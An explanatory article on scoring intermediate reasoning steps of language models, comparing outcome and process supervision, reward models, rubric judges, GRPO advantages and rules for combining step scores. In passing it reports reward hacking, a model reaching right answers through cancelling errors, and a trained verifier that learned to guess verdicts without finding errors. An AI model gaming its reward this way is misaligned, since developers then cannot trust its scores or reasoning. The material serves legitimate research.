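# Scoring intermediate reasoning in long model outputs with step scores and several evaluators

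## What is scored, who scores it and how does a score train a model?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. On questions that take several operations to answer, it usually does better if it first writes out its intermediate work, called a chain of reasoning. Developers grade these chains because the grades can be used for training, but the grading can go wrong in several ways. An evaluator is anything that scores a model's output, whether a few lines of code, a second model or a person.

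Take a small problem. A school buys 5 boxes of 12 pencils, gives 18 pencils to the library and divides the rest equally among 6 classes. How many pencils does each class get? A model might write:

1. 5 × 12 = 60 pencils in all.
2. 60 − 18 = 42 pencils left.
3. 42 ÷ 6 = 7 pencils for each class.
4. The answer is 7.

Each line is a step, a unit of the output that can get its own score. In a longer task, a step might be one paragraph or one action by a software agent. Suppose a city council asks a model for a forty-paragraph report on whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones. The model searches for sources, writes about topics such as prices, winter range and depots, and ends with a recommendation. No answer key exists for that recommendation, and paragraph 40 may depend on a false price in paragraph 6.

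In both cases the evaluator sees text, which may not match the computation inside the network, as Uesato, Kushman and colleagues warned in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). A good score for a step therefore doesn't prove that the model reasoned that way.

### One grade at the end, or a grade for each step

A reward is the number that a training method tries to raise. Outcome supervision gives the model one reward for the finished output, while process supervision grades each step.

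For the correct pencil solution the two come to the same thing. They part when something goes wrong. Suppose the model writes 60 − 18 = 48 in step 2, then 48 ÷ 6 = 8. Outcome supervision returns a zero for the whole chain, while process supervision puts the fault in step 2. (What to do with step 3, which is sound arithmetic on a wrong number, is a matter of convention. Uesato and colleagues counted every step after the first major mistake as incorrect. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, supervised only up to the first incorrect step.)

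The more awkward case is two errors that cancel. If the model writes 60 − 18 = 48 and then 48 ÷ 6 = 7, the final answer is right and outcome supervision gives full marks. This happened with a model that Uesato and colleagues trained on final answers. Asked how many face masks a man uses every two days, it wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the correct 12.

### The kinds of evaluator

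| Evaluator | What it is | On the pencil problem | On the bus report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check | Code that tests the output against a fixed specification | Compares the final number with 7 | Can count words or test links, but cannot assess the argument |
| Outcome reward model (ORM) | A model trained to give one score to a complete output | One estimate that the solution is correct | One score for the report |
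| Process reward model (PRM) | A model trained to score each step | Four scores | Forty scores, if training data for such paragraphs exist |
| Prompted judge | A general language model with instructions to grade | A mark such as 9 out of 10 | A mark such as 7 out of 10 |
| Rubric-based judge | A prompted judge with a list of weighted criteria | "Subtracts the library's pencils": yes or no | "Compares running costs": yes or no |

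Where a rule-based check is possible, it takes little compute and its result is hard to dispute. The Chinese company DeepSeek had its reasoning model *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) put mathematical answers in a fixed format so that code could compare them with the known results, and it ran the model's programs against test cases. ORMs and PRMs need no answer key once trained, but training them requires labels. A judge can work from a prompt alone, without labels or an answer key.

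Rubrics make a judge's task more definite. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula in which the reward is the total weight of the criteria that the output meets, divided by the total weight of all criteria. Suppose the bus report is scored on three criteria: whether it compares running costs (weight 1.0), deals with winter range (0.7) and includes a timetable for converting the depots (0.3). A report that misses only winter range scores 1.3 ÷ 2.0 = 0.65. A rule-based check is then a rubric with a single criterion, "matches the answer key".

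Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on medical questions and tested it on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model scored 23.9% when trained on a judge's plain 1-to-10 marks and 35.9% when the judge had a rubric for each question. Much of that gain may come from the reference answers that the rubrics drew on, because the model scored 31.7% when the judge had the reference answer but no rubric. HealthBench also grades by rubric, which probably favours a model trained that way.

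Scoring a report on several criteria differs from scoring its steps. The 0.65 above is one reward for the whole report, however many criteria went into it, so training on it is outcome supervision. A rubric can also include criteria for the steps. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in mathematics that penalises spurious reasoning that a right-or-wrong check would miss. Such a criterion would catch the pencil solution whose errors cancel.

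### Choosing an output and training a model

Scores have two uses. A developer can sample many outputs from a model, score them and keep the highest-scoring one. This method is called best-of-N, and it leaves the model unchanged. The developer can also use the scores to train the model, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

The most important training method here is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Training compares each output's score with a baseline, the score a typical output would get. An older method, PPO, trains a second model of about the same size to predict this baseline. GRPO instead samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline.

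Run the pencil problem four times, and let two attempts reach 7 and two fail. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.5, and their standard deviation, which measures how far they spread around the mean, is also 0.5. Each output's advantage is

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

so the correct attempts get (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1 and the failed ones get −1. (Software that divides by three instead of four in computing the standard deviation would give ±0.87, which makes no real difference.) The update then makes every token of the first two attempts more likely and every token of the last two less likely.

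If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no training signal.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards, the update points from the average wrong attempt towards the average right one, and the factor that scales it is exactly the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With k correct attempts out of G, that factor is √(k(G − k)) ÷ G, which is 0.5 for two out of four, 0.43 for one out of four and zero for a unanimous group, where all attempts are right or all are wrong. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, they put the share of unanimous groups at 44% when each group has eight attempts.

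This also helps explain why a model cannot learn a behaviour this way if it almost never produces it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) ties the success of such training to whether the starting model already gives the desired behaviour enough probability. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, all sixteen attempts in a group will score zero about 98% of the time.

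Outcome supervision under GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage. The line "5 × 12 = 60" may well appear in all four pencil attempts, and the update then raises its probability twice and lowers it twice. Over many groups these changes roughly cancel, leaving a net effect on the lines that separate right attempts from wrong ones. This happens quickly with four lines but should take many more samples with forty paragraphs, since each report mixes good and bad paragraphs and gives them all the same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* therefore also has a process version, in which a PRM scores every step. The method normalises all the step scores in the group together, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and the steps after it.

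Reports add another difficulty because their scores usually fall between 0 and 1. Suppose a judge gives four bus reports 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. GRPO turns these into advantages of +0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the last, the same as it would for scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. If the judge gave the 0.6 arbitrarily, the model still learns from it as strongly as from a real failure. Dr. GRPO, a variant, leaves out the division, so the same scores give advantages of only +0.025 and −0.075.

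An evaluator that chooses well may still train a model badly, because choosing only requires scoring a good output highest, while training also depends on how much the scores vary. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward model's scores hardly vary across the outputs a model currently writes, true quality rises slowly, so a more accurate reward model can be worse for training. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap in practice, concluding that PRMs beat ORMs at ranking candidate solutions but not as a source of rewards during training. It suggests this is likely because PRMs have had too little training data and give noisy scores.

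Scoring mistakes also do more harm in training. When scores are used only to choose an answer, a mistake spoils that one answer, but training makes the model produce more of whatever earned the undeserved score. This is called reward hacking, where the measured reward rises without the improvement it was meant to measure. *DeepSeek-R1* gives it as a reason for using neither ORMs nor PRMs on reasoning tasks, although it does use trained reward models for general requests, where no rule-based check is available.

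### Two early comparisons

Two papers gave the contrast between outcome and process supervision its present form, though the models in both are now outdated.

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first full comparison of process and outcome supervision, using grade-school word problems much like the one about pencils. For process supervision, they trained a model to imitate solutions written by people. For outcome supervision, they trained the model on its own solutions that reached the right answer. Without a reward model, and with a majority vote over 96 samples, the process-supervised model got 22.3% of final answers wrong and the outcome-supervised model got 23.5% wrong. But among problems with a correct final answer, 11.4% of the process-supervised model's solutions contained a wrong step, compared with 19.8% for the outcome-supervised model. These last two figures are uncertain,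 ranging from 4.8% to 18.0% and from 7.9% to 31.7% respectively, depending on whether both annotators or only one had to see an error.

Uesato and colleagues closed much of the gap with an ORM. They trained the outcome-supervised model against an ORM's scores instead of the final answer and used an ORM to pick among its samples, which reduced reasoning errors to 5.5%. Although the ORM had learned only from final answers, its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with labels based on final answers only 77% of the time. They guess that such a model finds it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer. They also cautioned that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. A bus report, by contrast, can reach a popular recommendation through many wrong steps.

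Their PRM was trained on 9,856 step labels. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about eighty times as many in a dataset called PRM800K. It contains about 800,000 human labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, and each label marks a step as positive, negative or neutral. The problems came from MATH, a harder collection, and the labellers mostly saw solutions with wrong answers that the current PRM had scored highly.

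A model based on GPT-4 generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, and each evaluator picked one solution per problem. In the conference version of the paper, Lightman and colleagues (2024) report that the PRM's pick was correct for 78.2% of problems and the ORM's for 72.4%, while taking the most common answer gave 69.6%. They acknowledge that the comparison was not fair, because the ORM was trained on ten times as many solutions, but these had not been selected for difficulty.

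Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which only the kind of label differed. The large PRM supplied the labels in place of humans, and small reward models trained on identical solutions then chose among 500 candidates per problem. The models trained on step labels did better at every training set size. This is the better evidence of the two, and it is consistent with the earlier near-tie, because a little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision. It applies only to choosing between solutions, since they never trained the model that wrote the solutions on the PRM's scores.

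Later researchers replaced much of the human labelling with automatic methods and built PRMs that write a critique before they give a score. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces this development. *DeepSeek-R1* showed that outcome supervision can greatly improve a model when its answers can be checked. R1-Zero, an early version trained with rule-based rewards for accuracy and format and no step scores, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

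### How finely to score, and with how many evaluators

Anyone who designs a reward has to decide how finely to score, from one grade for the whole output down to a grade for each step, and how many evaluators to use. The two decisions are independent. Either a single judge or a panel can grade the bus report once or grade each of its forty paragraphs. A panel is several evaluators that score the same output under some rule for combining their scores.

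Finer scores help to locate an error, such as the false price in paragraph 6, if the evaluator can recognise it. A larger panel helps when its members make different mistakes, because one judge's mistake then counts for less, but three overall grades still do not show which paragraph is wrong. Finer scores and larger panels both cost money, and the costs multiply. *DeepSeek-R1* used groups of sixteen outputs per prompt. For sixteen bus reports, one judge giving overall grades produces 16 scores, while three judges grading every paragraph produce 1,920.

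## What does a score for the next step measure?

A next-step score is a score for one step, given the task and everything written before that step. Two evaluators can both give a step 0.6 and mean different things by it. One number may estimate the probability that the step is correct, the other the probability that the model will go on to solve the problem. Four meanings are common:

- correctness: the step is true and follows from the text before it
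- value: the probability that a given model, continuing from this point, will succeed
- advantage: the value after the step minus the value before it, or how far the step raised the chance of success
- comparison: how the step stands against other steps that the model could have written at the same point

### One prefix and three next steps

Suppose a small model has begun the pencil problem with "5 × 12 = 60 pencils in all". A developer has it finish from this prefix (the text so far) 20 times, and 12 of the attempts reach the right answer of 7. Most of the others leave out the library's 18 pencils.

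Here are three possible next steps. "So the school has 60 pencils" is true but only restates the line before, and 12 of 20 continuations still succeed after it. "60 − 18 = 42 pencils left" is correct and useful, and 18 of 20 succeed. "60 − 18 = 48 pencils left" is wrong, but it now accounts for the library, and continuations often correct the subtraction later, so 11 of 20 succeed.

| Next step | Correct? | Value | Advantage | Value minus the mean of the three |
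|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | Yes | 0.60 | 0 | −0.08 |
| Useful step | Yes | 0.90 | +0.30 | +0.22 |
| Wrong but recoverable step | No | 0.55 | −0.05 | −0.13 |

The restatement gets the same correctness score as the useful step, but its value is close to that of the wrong step. Its advantage is exactly zero. When the three steps are compared with each other, the restatement scores below average, though it would rank first if the useful step were not among the candidates.

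Value and advantage rank these three steps in the same order, because advantage subtracts the same 0.60 from each step's value. The rankings can differ when the steps come from different prefixes. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares a step that raises the chance of success from 10% to 50% with one that lowers it from 60% to 55%, as the wrong subtraction does here. The wrong subtraction has the higher value (0.55 against 0.50), but the step that raises the chance of success has the higher advantage (+0.40 against −0.05).

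Advantage compares a step with the model's average next step, because the value before a step is the average value of all the steps the model might write next, weighted by how often it writes them. (The numbers above are consistent if the model writes the useful step 10% of the time, the restatement 30% and the wrong step 60%.) A direct comparison instead depends on which candidates the evaluator is given.

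Value and advantage also depend on the model that completes the solution. If the model makes four attempts after each step and one correct attempt is enough for success, the value of the prefix is 1 − 0.4⁴ = 0.974. The useful step then raises it by less than 0.03, and the wrong step lowers it by less than 0.02. If the model can recover from any earlier mistake, every such mistake looks harmless in these scores.

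Twenty continuations of each step are too few to measure how much the wrong step lowers the chance of a correct answer. If the true values are 0.60 for the restatement and 0.55 for the wrong step, the wrong step will score at least as well as the restatement in about 44% of such experiments. The gap would reach twice its standard error only with nearly 800 continuations of each.

### Why advantages add up and values do not

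One way to turn step scores into a reward is to add them up along the chain. A policy is a rule for choosing the next step, such as a language model, and its Q-function gives the value of taking a given step and then following the policy. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that the advantages of any policy make an optimal reward of this kind, while Q-function values can give a misleading one.

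The proof works because the intermediate values cancel when the gains are added. Suppose a chain starts at a value of 0.50 and moves to 0.60, then 0.90, then a correct answer, which counts as 1. The gains are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.10, which add up to 0.50, the final reward minus the starting value. Any other route from the same start to a correct answer has the same total, and every failed chain has a total of −0.50. The largest total therefore always belongs to a chain with the best outcome.

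Summed values do not cancel in this way, and Jia and colleagues construct a two-step problem where this leads to a worse result. The first step leads to branch b or branch c and earns nothing. The second step can earn 1 or 0 in b, and 2/3 or 1/2 in c. The reference policy, whose values serve as scores, takes the worse option in both branches, so the first step has a value of 0 if it leads to b and 1/2 if it leads to c.

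| | Branch b | Branch c |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with the best second step | 1 | 2/3 |
| Sum of values | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 |
| Sum of advantages | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A model that maximises summed values goes to c and earns 2/3 when it could have earned 1. The extra 1/2 comes from the reference policy playing poorly in b, which doesn't matter for a model that plays b well.

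The theorem is about totals, not single steps. A model that took the step with the highest advantage at each point would also go to c here, since 1/2 is greater than 0. Some reference policies are also more useful than others. If the reference policy never succeeds, every advantage is zero until the last step, and the total is just the outcome reward again. The guarantee also weakens as the estimates of advantage get worse.

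A reward that is optimal in this sense is optimal for reaching whatever counts as success. In the pencil solution whose two errors cancel, the false line "48 ÷ 6 = 7" has a large positive advantage if only the final answer counts, because it changes that answer from 8 to the correct 7. A developer who also wants sound reasoning still needs labels for whether each step is correct.

### Labels from people and from sampled continuations

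ProcessBench is the usual test of a step evaluator. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 3,400 test cases in mathematics, from grade-school to Olympiad level, with solutions from 12 models annotated by human experts. The evaluator has to identify the earliest wrong step in each solution or conclude that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so an evaluator that never finds an error scores zero. ProcessBench tests only correctness, so a perfect estimator of value could do badly on it.

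Human labellers try to judge each step's correctness directly, but they are expensive. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 56.5 for a 7-billion-parameter evaluator trained on PRM800K, OpenAI's set of human step labels.

Math-Shepherd (Wang et al., 2023) established the use of sampled continuations instead of human labels to score steps. A model finishes the solution several times from the end of each step, and the share of continuations that reach the correct final answer estimates the step's value. This requires problems with known answers. Developers often convert the share to a pass or fail, passing a step if any continuation reaches the correct answer.

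All three steps in the pencil example pass under that rule, including the wrong one. The rule can also reject a sound step on a hard problem because the model cannot finish from there. Xiong and colleagues found that 70.2% of the steps from one small model passed, and they had to balance the training data to stop their evaluator from approving nearly every step. They list the original Math-Shepherd evaluator at 31.5 on ProcessBench.

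They also tried labels for progress. One version divides the value after a step by the value before it and passes the step if the ratio is above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, used in one experiment, the wrong subtraction still passes because 0.55 ÷ 0.60 = 0.92. Another adds a multiple of the advantage to the value, with the best of several attempts as the reference policy. For their 7-billion-parameter judge, progress labels raised the ProcessBench score from 53.8 to 60.5 with the ratio and 61.9 with the sum. They did not clearly help a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, which scored 36.1 with value labels and 36.2 and 34.8 with the two kinds of progress label, or a plain 7-billion-parameter classifier.

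This kind of labelling is slow. Xiong and colleagues needed about 14 days on eight A100 processors to label solutions to 40,000 problems with sixteen continuations per step. The method is even less suited to long texts. Labelling the forty-paragraph bus report with sixteen continuations after every paragraph would require generating about 310 reports' worth of text, and an evaluator would still have to grade more than 600 endings.

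Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, avoid most of this computation by reading probabilities from the model. They measure how much a step raises the log-probability of the correct answer and subtract the average rise for several wrong answers. If "60 − 18 = 42" doubles the probability of 7 and halves the probability of the wrong answer 8, its score is ln 2 + ln 2, or about 1.39. The method took 84% less time than sampling eight continuations per step and generated 98% fewer tokens. An evaluator trained on the resulting labels scored 58.8 on PRMBench, another test of step evaluators, compared with 38.8 for one trained on labels from sampled continuations. The scores are noisy for the first steps of a solution, when the model is still far from any answer, so one variant uses sampled continuations at the start.

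Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, also score steps without using the correct answer. They derive the scores from a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. A step gets a high score if the model concentrates its routing on the chosen subnetworks and does so steadily. This score measures confidence and has none of the four meanings, though it tends to rise and fall with step quality as scored by other trained evaluators. That comparison provides little evidence about errors that all of those evaluators share.

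### Labels from repeated verification and from verdicts alone

Rahman and colleagues use a judge model to label each step as correct or incorrect, without needing to know the right answer. To reduce labelling errors, they have the judge, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, check every step of each solution sixteen times, and they take the majority label for each step. They then train a smaller evaluator on a verification that matches the majority at every step.

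The trained evaluator scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 for one trained on single verifications. A third version, trained on labels from a judge that had seen the correct answer, scored 66.4. The lead over the third version is small, but any lead is surprising. Rahman and colleagues explain that seeing the answer anchors the judge, so it passes flawed steps when the solution's final answer is right and faults sound steps when it is wrong. They also labelled 788 steps without seeing the judge's labels. The judge's majority verdict agreed with them on 89% of steps, and a single verification agreed on 76%.

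Verifying a solution sixteen times takes fewer runs than generating sixteen continuations for each step, because one verification covers all the steps. For a solution with around seven steps, that is 16 runs instead of more than 100. However, voting doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes most of the time.

Fan and colleagues train without reference step labels. Their method, TIPS, has a model read a solution, reason about it, label each step and then give a verdict on the whole solution. The reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise, and GRPO reinforces everything in the better responses, including the step labels. The idea is that a model that checks the steps properly will get the verdict right more often.

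A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that reasons at length improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench after training on only 3,200 solutions with known outcomes. A version that doesn't reason at length improved from 63.8 to 77.7. The gain seems to depend almost entirely on the model writing out its reasoning. When Fan and colleagues had the second model output labels without reasoning first, training added 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 with reasoning.

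They also derive a lower bound on how much the reasoning must reveal about the steps:

information about the steps ≥ uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning − uncertainty due to wrong verdicts − uncertainty about the outcome that remains once every step label is known

Suppose two outcomes are equally likely before any reasoning (1 bit of uncertainty), the model gets 10% of its verdicts wrong (0.47 bits left), and knowing the step labels would leave 0.10 bits. The reasoning must then contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.10 = 0.43 bits of information about the steps. If the step labels left 0.50 bits instead, the bound would fall to 0.03 bits, so accurate verdicts would guarantee almost no information about the steps in the reasoning.

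Mathematics is close to the favourable case, but agent tasks are not. On AgentProcessBench, where the evaluator has to find the first error in a software agent's run, TIPS raised average accuracy by only 2.5 to 5.4 points across three models, to between 45.0% and 49.1%. One model gained 17.2 points on one set of tasks but lost 3.2 on another. Fan and colleagues point out that an agent often fails because it left out an action, gathered too little evidence or explored to no purpose, in which case no single step is plainly invalid. The bus report is probably more like these tasks than like a pencil problem.

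The training can go wrong even in mathematics. An older Qwen model quickly got better at verdicts, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell, apparently because the model had learned to guess that a solution was wrong without locating the error. Fan and colleagues suggest stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and responses start to get shorter.

| Evaluator | Source of step labels | ProcessBench F1 |
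|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | Sampled continuations, value | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B, trained on PRM800K | People | 56.5 |
| Xiong and colleagues, 7B | Sampled continuations, progress | 61.9 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | None | 61.9 |
| Rahman and colleagues, 14B | Majority of 16 verifications | 67.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | None | 79.3 |
| Fan and colleagues, 4B | Outcome verdicts only | 85.2 |
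| o1-mini, prompted | None | 87.9 |

These evaluators started from different models (7B means 7 billion parameters), so the table cannot isolate the effect of the labels. Fan and colleagues ran a fairer test by training several evaluators from one 4-billion-parameter model. The evaluator trained on sampled continuations scored 61.7, below the 63.8 that the same model scored with only a prompt and no training. TIPS scored 77.7. But the evaluator trained on sampled continuations gave its scores without reasoning first, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels either.

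### How a judge arrives at its score

StepWiser, a judge, reads the problem, the earlier steps and the new step, then writes an analysis and ends with "Positive" or "Negative". Xiong and colleagues trained it with GRPO, rewarding it when this verdict matched the label from sampled continuations. With ratio labels, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 60.5 on ProcessBench, and 47.9 when it had to give the verdict without an analysis. The analysis raised the smaller version's score by about two points.

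Whether reasoning before scoring helps depends on how the evaluator is trained. When Rahman and colleagues trained evaluators to imitate finished verifications, the one that wrote out its reasons scored 65.7 and the one that gave only labels scored 67.5. Xiong and colleagues' smaller judge, when also trained by imitation, scored 23.1, slightly worse than a plain classifier. The large gains come from reinforcement learning, which can reinforce the kinds of analysis that lead to correct verdicts.

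StepWiser also mixes two of the meanings. Its prompt has the judge check the new step for explicit errors, which tests correctness, but the labels that determine the judge's reward measure value or progress. The judge can therefore lose reward for correctly approving a harmless restatement or rejecting a recoverable slip.

A prompted judge can mix even more into one number. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning*, wrote a four-point scale for the next step in answering questions about long documents. In short, the scale runs:

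1. The step invents facts or makes a senseless leap.
2. It repeats what is already there, or follows an earlier mistake.
3. It is a valid move forward.
4. It brings a real insight or a needed correction, and gives the best chance of a right answer.

The restatement about 60 pencils would get a 2 and the useful subtraction at least a 3, though both are correct. A 2 could also mean that the step is false because it builds on an error, and someone who sees only the number cannot tell which meaning applies.

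Guan and colleagues used this scale in a preliminary study to choose among sampled reasoning steps, and it brought no improvement. This is weak evidence against the scale, because the steps barely differed. The model had already picked its quotations from the documents, and 96.5% of the reasoning sampled after that was equivalent. Choosing among different sets of quotations raised accuracy by 9 points, so the reward they later used in training scores the quotations. It uses a separate five-point scale, and the judge is instructed to mark each set relative to the others, so the score only measures how the sets compare.

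*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) gets finer scores from a judge, without training it, by averaging the possible marks weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. On a five-point scale, a judge that puts 60% on 4 and 40% on 5 gives an average of 4.4, while one that puts 90% on 4 and 10% on 3 gives 3.9, even if the written mark is "4" in both cases.

On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out at a computer's command line, a judge's printed marks tied in 26.7% of comparisons between two runs, and the averages never did. Accuracy at picking the successful run rose from 73.1% to 77.5% as the scale became finer. Averaging sometimes breaks a tie in favour of the wrong run. In one pair that Kwok and colleagues scored a hundred times, the printed marks were higher for the right run 12 times and tied 88 times, so tossing a coin for each tie would have picked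 the right run about 56 times. Averages on the same five-point scale were higher for the right run 69 times and for the wrong one 31 times. On a twenty-point scale, the counts were 77 and 23.

Kwok and colleagues also applied the method to unfinished runs, scoring the work up to each step. In successful runs the scores rose steadily, with a rank correlation of 0.848 between score and step number. They also tended to rise in failed runs, where the correlation was 0.769. A value estimate ought to fall towards zero as a run fails, so these scores seem to reflect how much work the agent has done at least as much as whether it will succeed. However, a rank correlation doesn't measure the size of each rise, and the scores in the failed run they show in detail stay low throughout.

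### Where one step ends and the next begins

All these scores require the text to be split into steps, usually at blank lines. Xiong and colleagues give an example from mathematical writing in which "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" becomes one step and the equation it introduces becomes the next. The first step contains nothing that a judge could mark right or wrong.

Xiong and colleagues instead had a large model divide solutions so that each step served one purpose, with a new step starting when the purpose changed, for example from solving an equation to checking the result. They then trained the solving model to mark these steps as it wrote. This cut the 7-billion-parameter model's average solution from 9.9 steps to 6.8, with no change in accuracy on a standard test (73.3%). At sixteen continuations per step, a solution needs about 109 continuations instead of 158. Cutting at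 blank lines is a bigger problem for models that reason at length, because it typically breaks their chains into more than 150 pieces of about 30 tokens each. Xiong and colleagues did not test their method on such models.

Where the output is cut into steps also changes the scores. Suppose the small model writes "60 − 18 = 48" and then "No, that should be 42". As two steps, these have advantages of −0.05 and +0.35, which add up to the +0.30 they have as one step. Values don't add up this way, since the two steps have values of 0.55 and 0.90 and the single step has a value of 0.90. If the steps are scored for correctness, the first of the two is wrong and the second is right. The single step is wrong if the rule is that any mistake makes a step wrong, but right if only the conclusion counts.

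Smaller steps locate an error more exactly, but each one changes the chance of success less, so its advantage is harder to measure. If a developer splits a step with an advantage of +0.30 into six steps of +0.05 each, every smaller step needs about 36 times as many continuations for the same relative precision, and labelling the whole passage takes roughly 200 times as many.

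## How are step scores combined into one score for a chain?

To pick one of sixteen solutions, a developer has to combine each solution's step scores into a single number, the chain score. Different methods of combining them can rank the same chains in different orders, even when every step score is accurate.

### Six rules and three chains

Suppose a chain has n steps and an evaluator gives each a score between 0 and 1.

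| Rule | Chain score | Assumption about errors |
|---|---|---|
| Product | All scores multiplied together | One error ruins the chain, and each step adds its own risk |
| Minimum | The lowest score | One error ruins the chain, and doubts about different steps overlap |
| Mean | The sum of the scores divided by n | An error harms only its own step |
| Sum | All scores added up | An error harms only its own step, and every extra step is worth something |
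| Last score | The score of step n | The last score already reflects every earlier error |
| First-error rule | The position of the first failed step divided by n, or 1 if no step fails | Nothing after the first error counts |

If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole chain is correct, whether or not the steps are independent. If each score is instead a probability not conditioned on the other steps, the lowest score is an upper limit on the probability that the whole chain is correct, because the chain is correct only if every step is. The two probabilities are equal only if the other steps never fail unless the lowest-scoring step also fails, for example because they all rest on the same reading of the question.

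In this example, chain A has four steps scored 0.9 each, and chain B has ten scored 0.95 each. Chain C also has ten steps, with the second scored 0.2 and the others 0.99 each.

| Rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.18 | A, B, C |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.20 | B, A, C |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | B, C, A |
| Sum | 3.6 | 9.5 | 9.1 | B, C, A |
| Last score | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | C, B, A |
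| First-error rule (a step fails below 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | A and B tie, then C |

Each chain comes first under at least one rule. B scores below A under the product only because it has ten steps; with eight, it would score higher. The mean places C above A, although the evaluator gives C's second step an 80% chance of being wrong. The last score also puts C first, which is right if a later step corrected the error, but wrong if the later steps follow correctly from a false number and the last score doesn't reflect that.

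*Grounding the Score* (2026), which deals with questions about images, uses the geometric mean, the nth root of the product. This removes the penalty for length, but a low score still counts for more than in the ordinary mean. The geometric mean is 0.90 for A, 0.95 for B and 0.84 for C. In tests that involved picking one of eight solutions, it did best or nearly best among several rules, including the first-error rule and a "streak" rule that gives growing credit for consecutive correct steps. Under that paper's first-error formula, a chain whose only error is in its last step scores n ÷ n = 1, the same as a chain with no error.

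### The rule has to fit what the scores measure

The product and the minimum make sense for scores that measure correctness, but not for values. Suppose the values after the four steps of a correct pencil solution are 0.60, 0.90, 1 and 1. The product is 0.54 and the minimum is 0.60, even though the finished solution is correct. The 0.60 is only the model's chance of success before it wrote the useful subtraction. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) makes this argument and recommends the last score for PRMs trained on sampled continuations. In its tests, the last score clearly beat the product and the minimum for several such PRMs, but the product and the minimum did better for PRMs trained on labels from people or judges.

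Several older results on using the last step's score for the whole chain seem to conflict because they used different kinds of training labels. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that the last score did poorly with PRM800K's human labels and much better with Math-Shepherd's automatic ones. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (2024) also found that the last score worked best with labels from sampled continuations. Using only the last score makes a PRM function as an ORM, but this PRM still outperformed an actual ORM. The paper suggests that training on step labels may help an evaluator learn even if nobody uses its intermediate scores.

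*Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) found that with automatic labels, the best rules favour high scores. One of these rules averages the odds, p ÷ (1 − p), which gives 9 for A, 19 for B and 89 for C. Such rules may work best because low scores are less trustworthy than high ones. When scores come from sampled continuations, a sound step can score low because the model could not finish a hard problem from it.

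For correctness scores, the evidence mostly favours taking the minimum, but not always by much. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) found the minimum much better than both kinds of mean for judging whether solutions were valid. For judging redundancy, the means did slightly better than the score of the most redundant step, perhaps because averaging reduces noise. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found the mean slightly better than the minimum but adopted the minimum on the principle that a single error invalidates a proof.

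### How false alarms accumulate

Any rule that rejects a chain for one bad step is more likely to reject a sound chain the longer the chain is. If an evaluator wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, independently of each other, and any flag rejects the chain, a sound chain of n steps passes with probability 0.98ⁿ.

| Steps in a sound chain | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 4 | 92% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 40 | 45% |
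| 100 | 13% |

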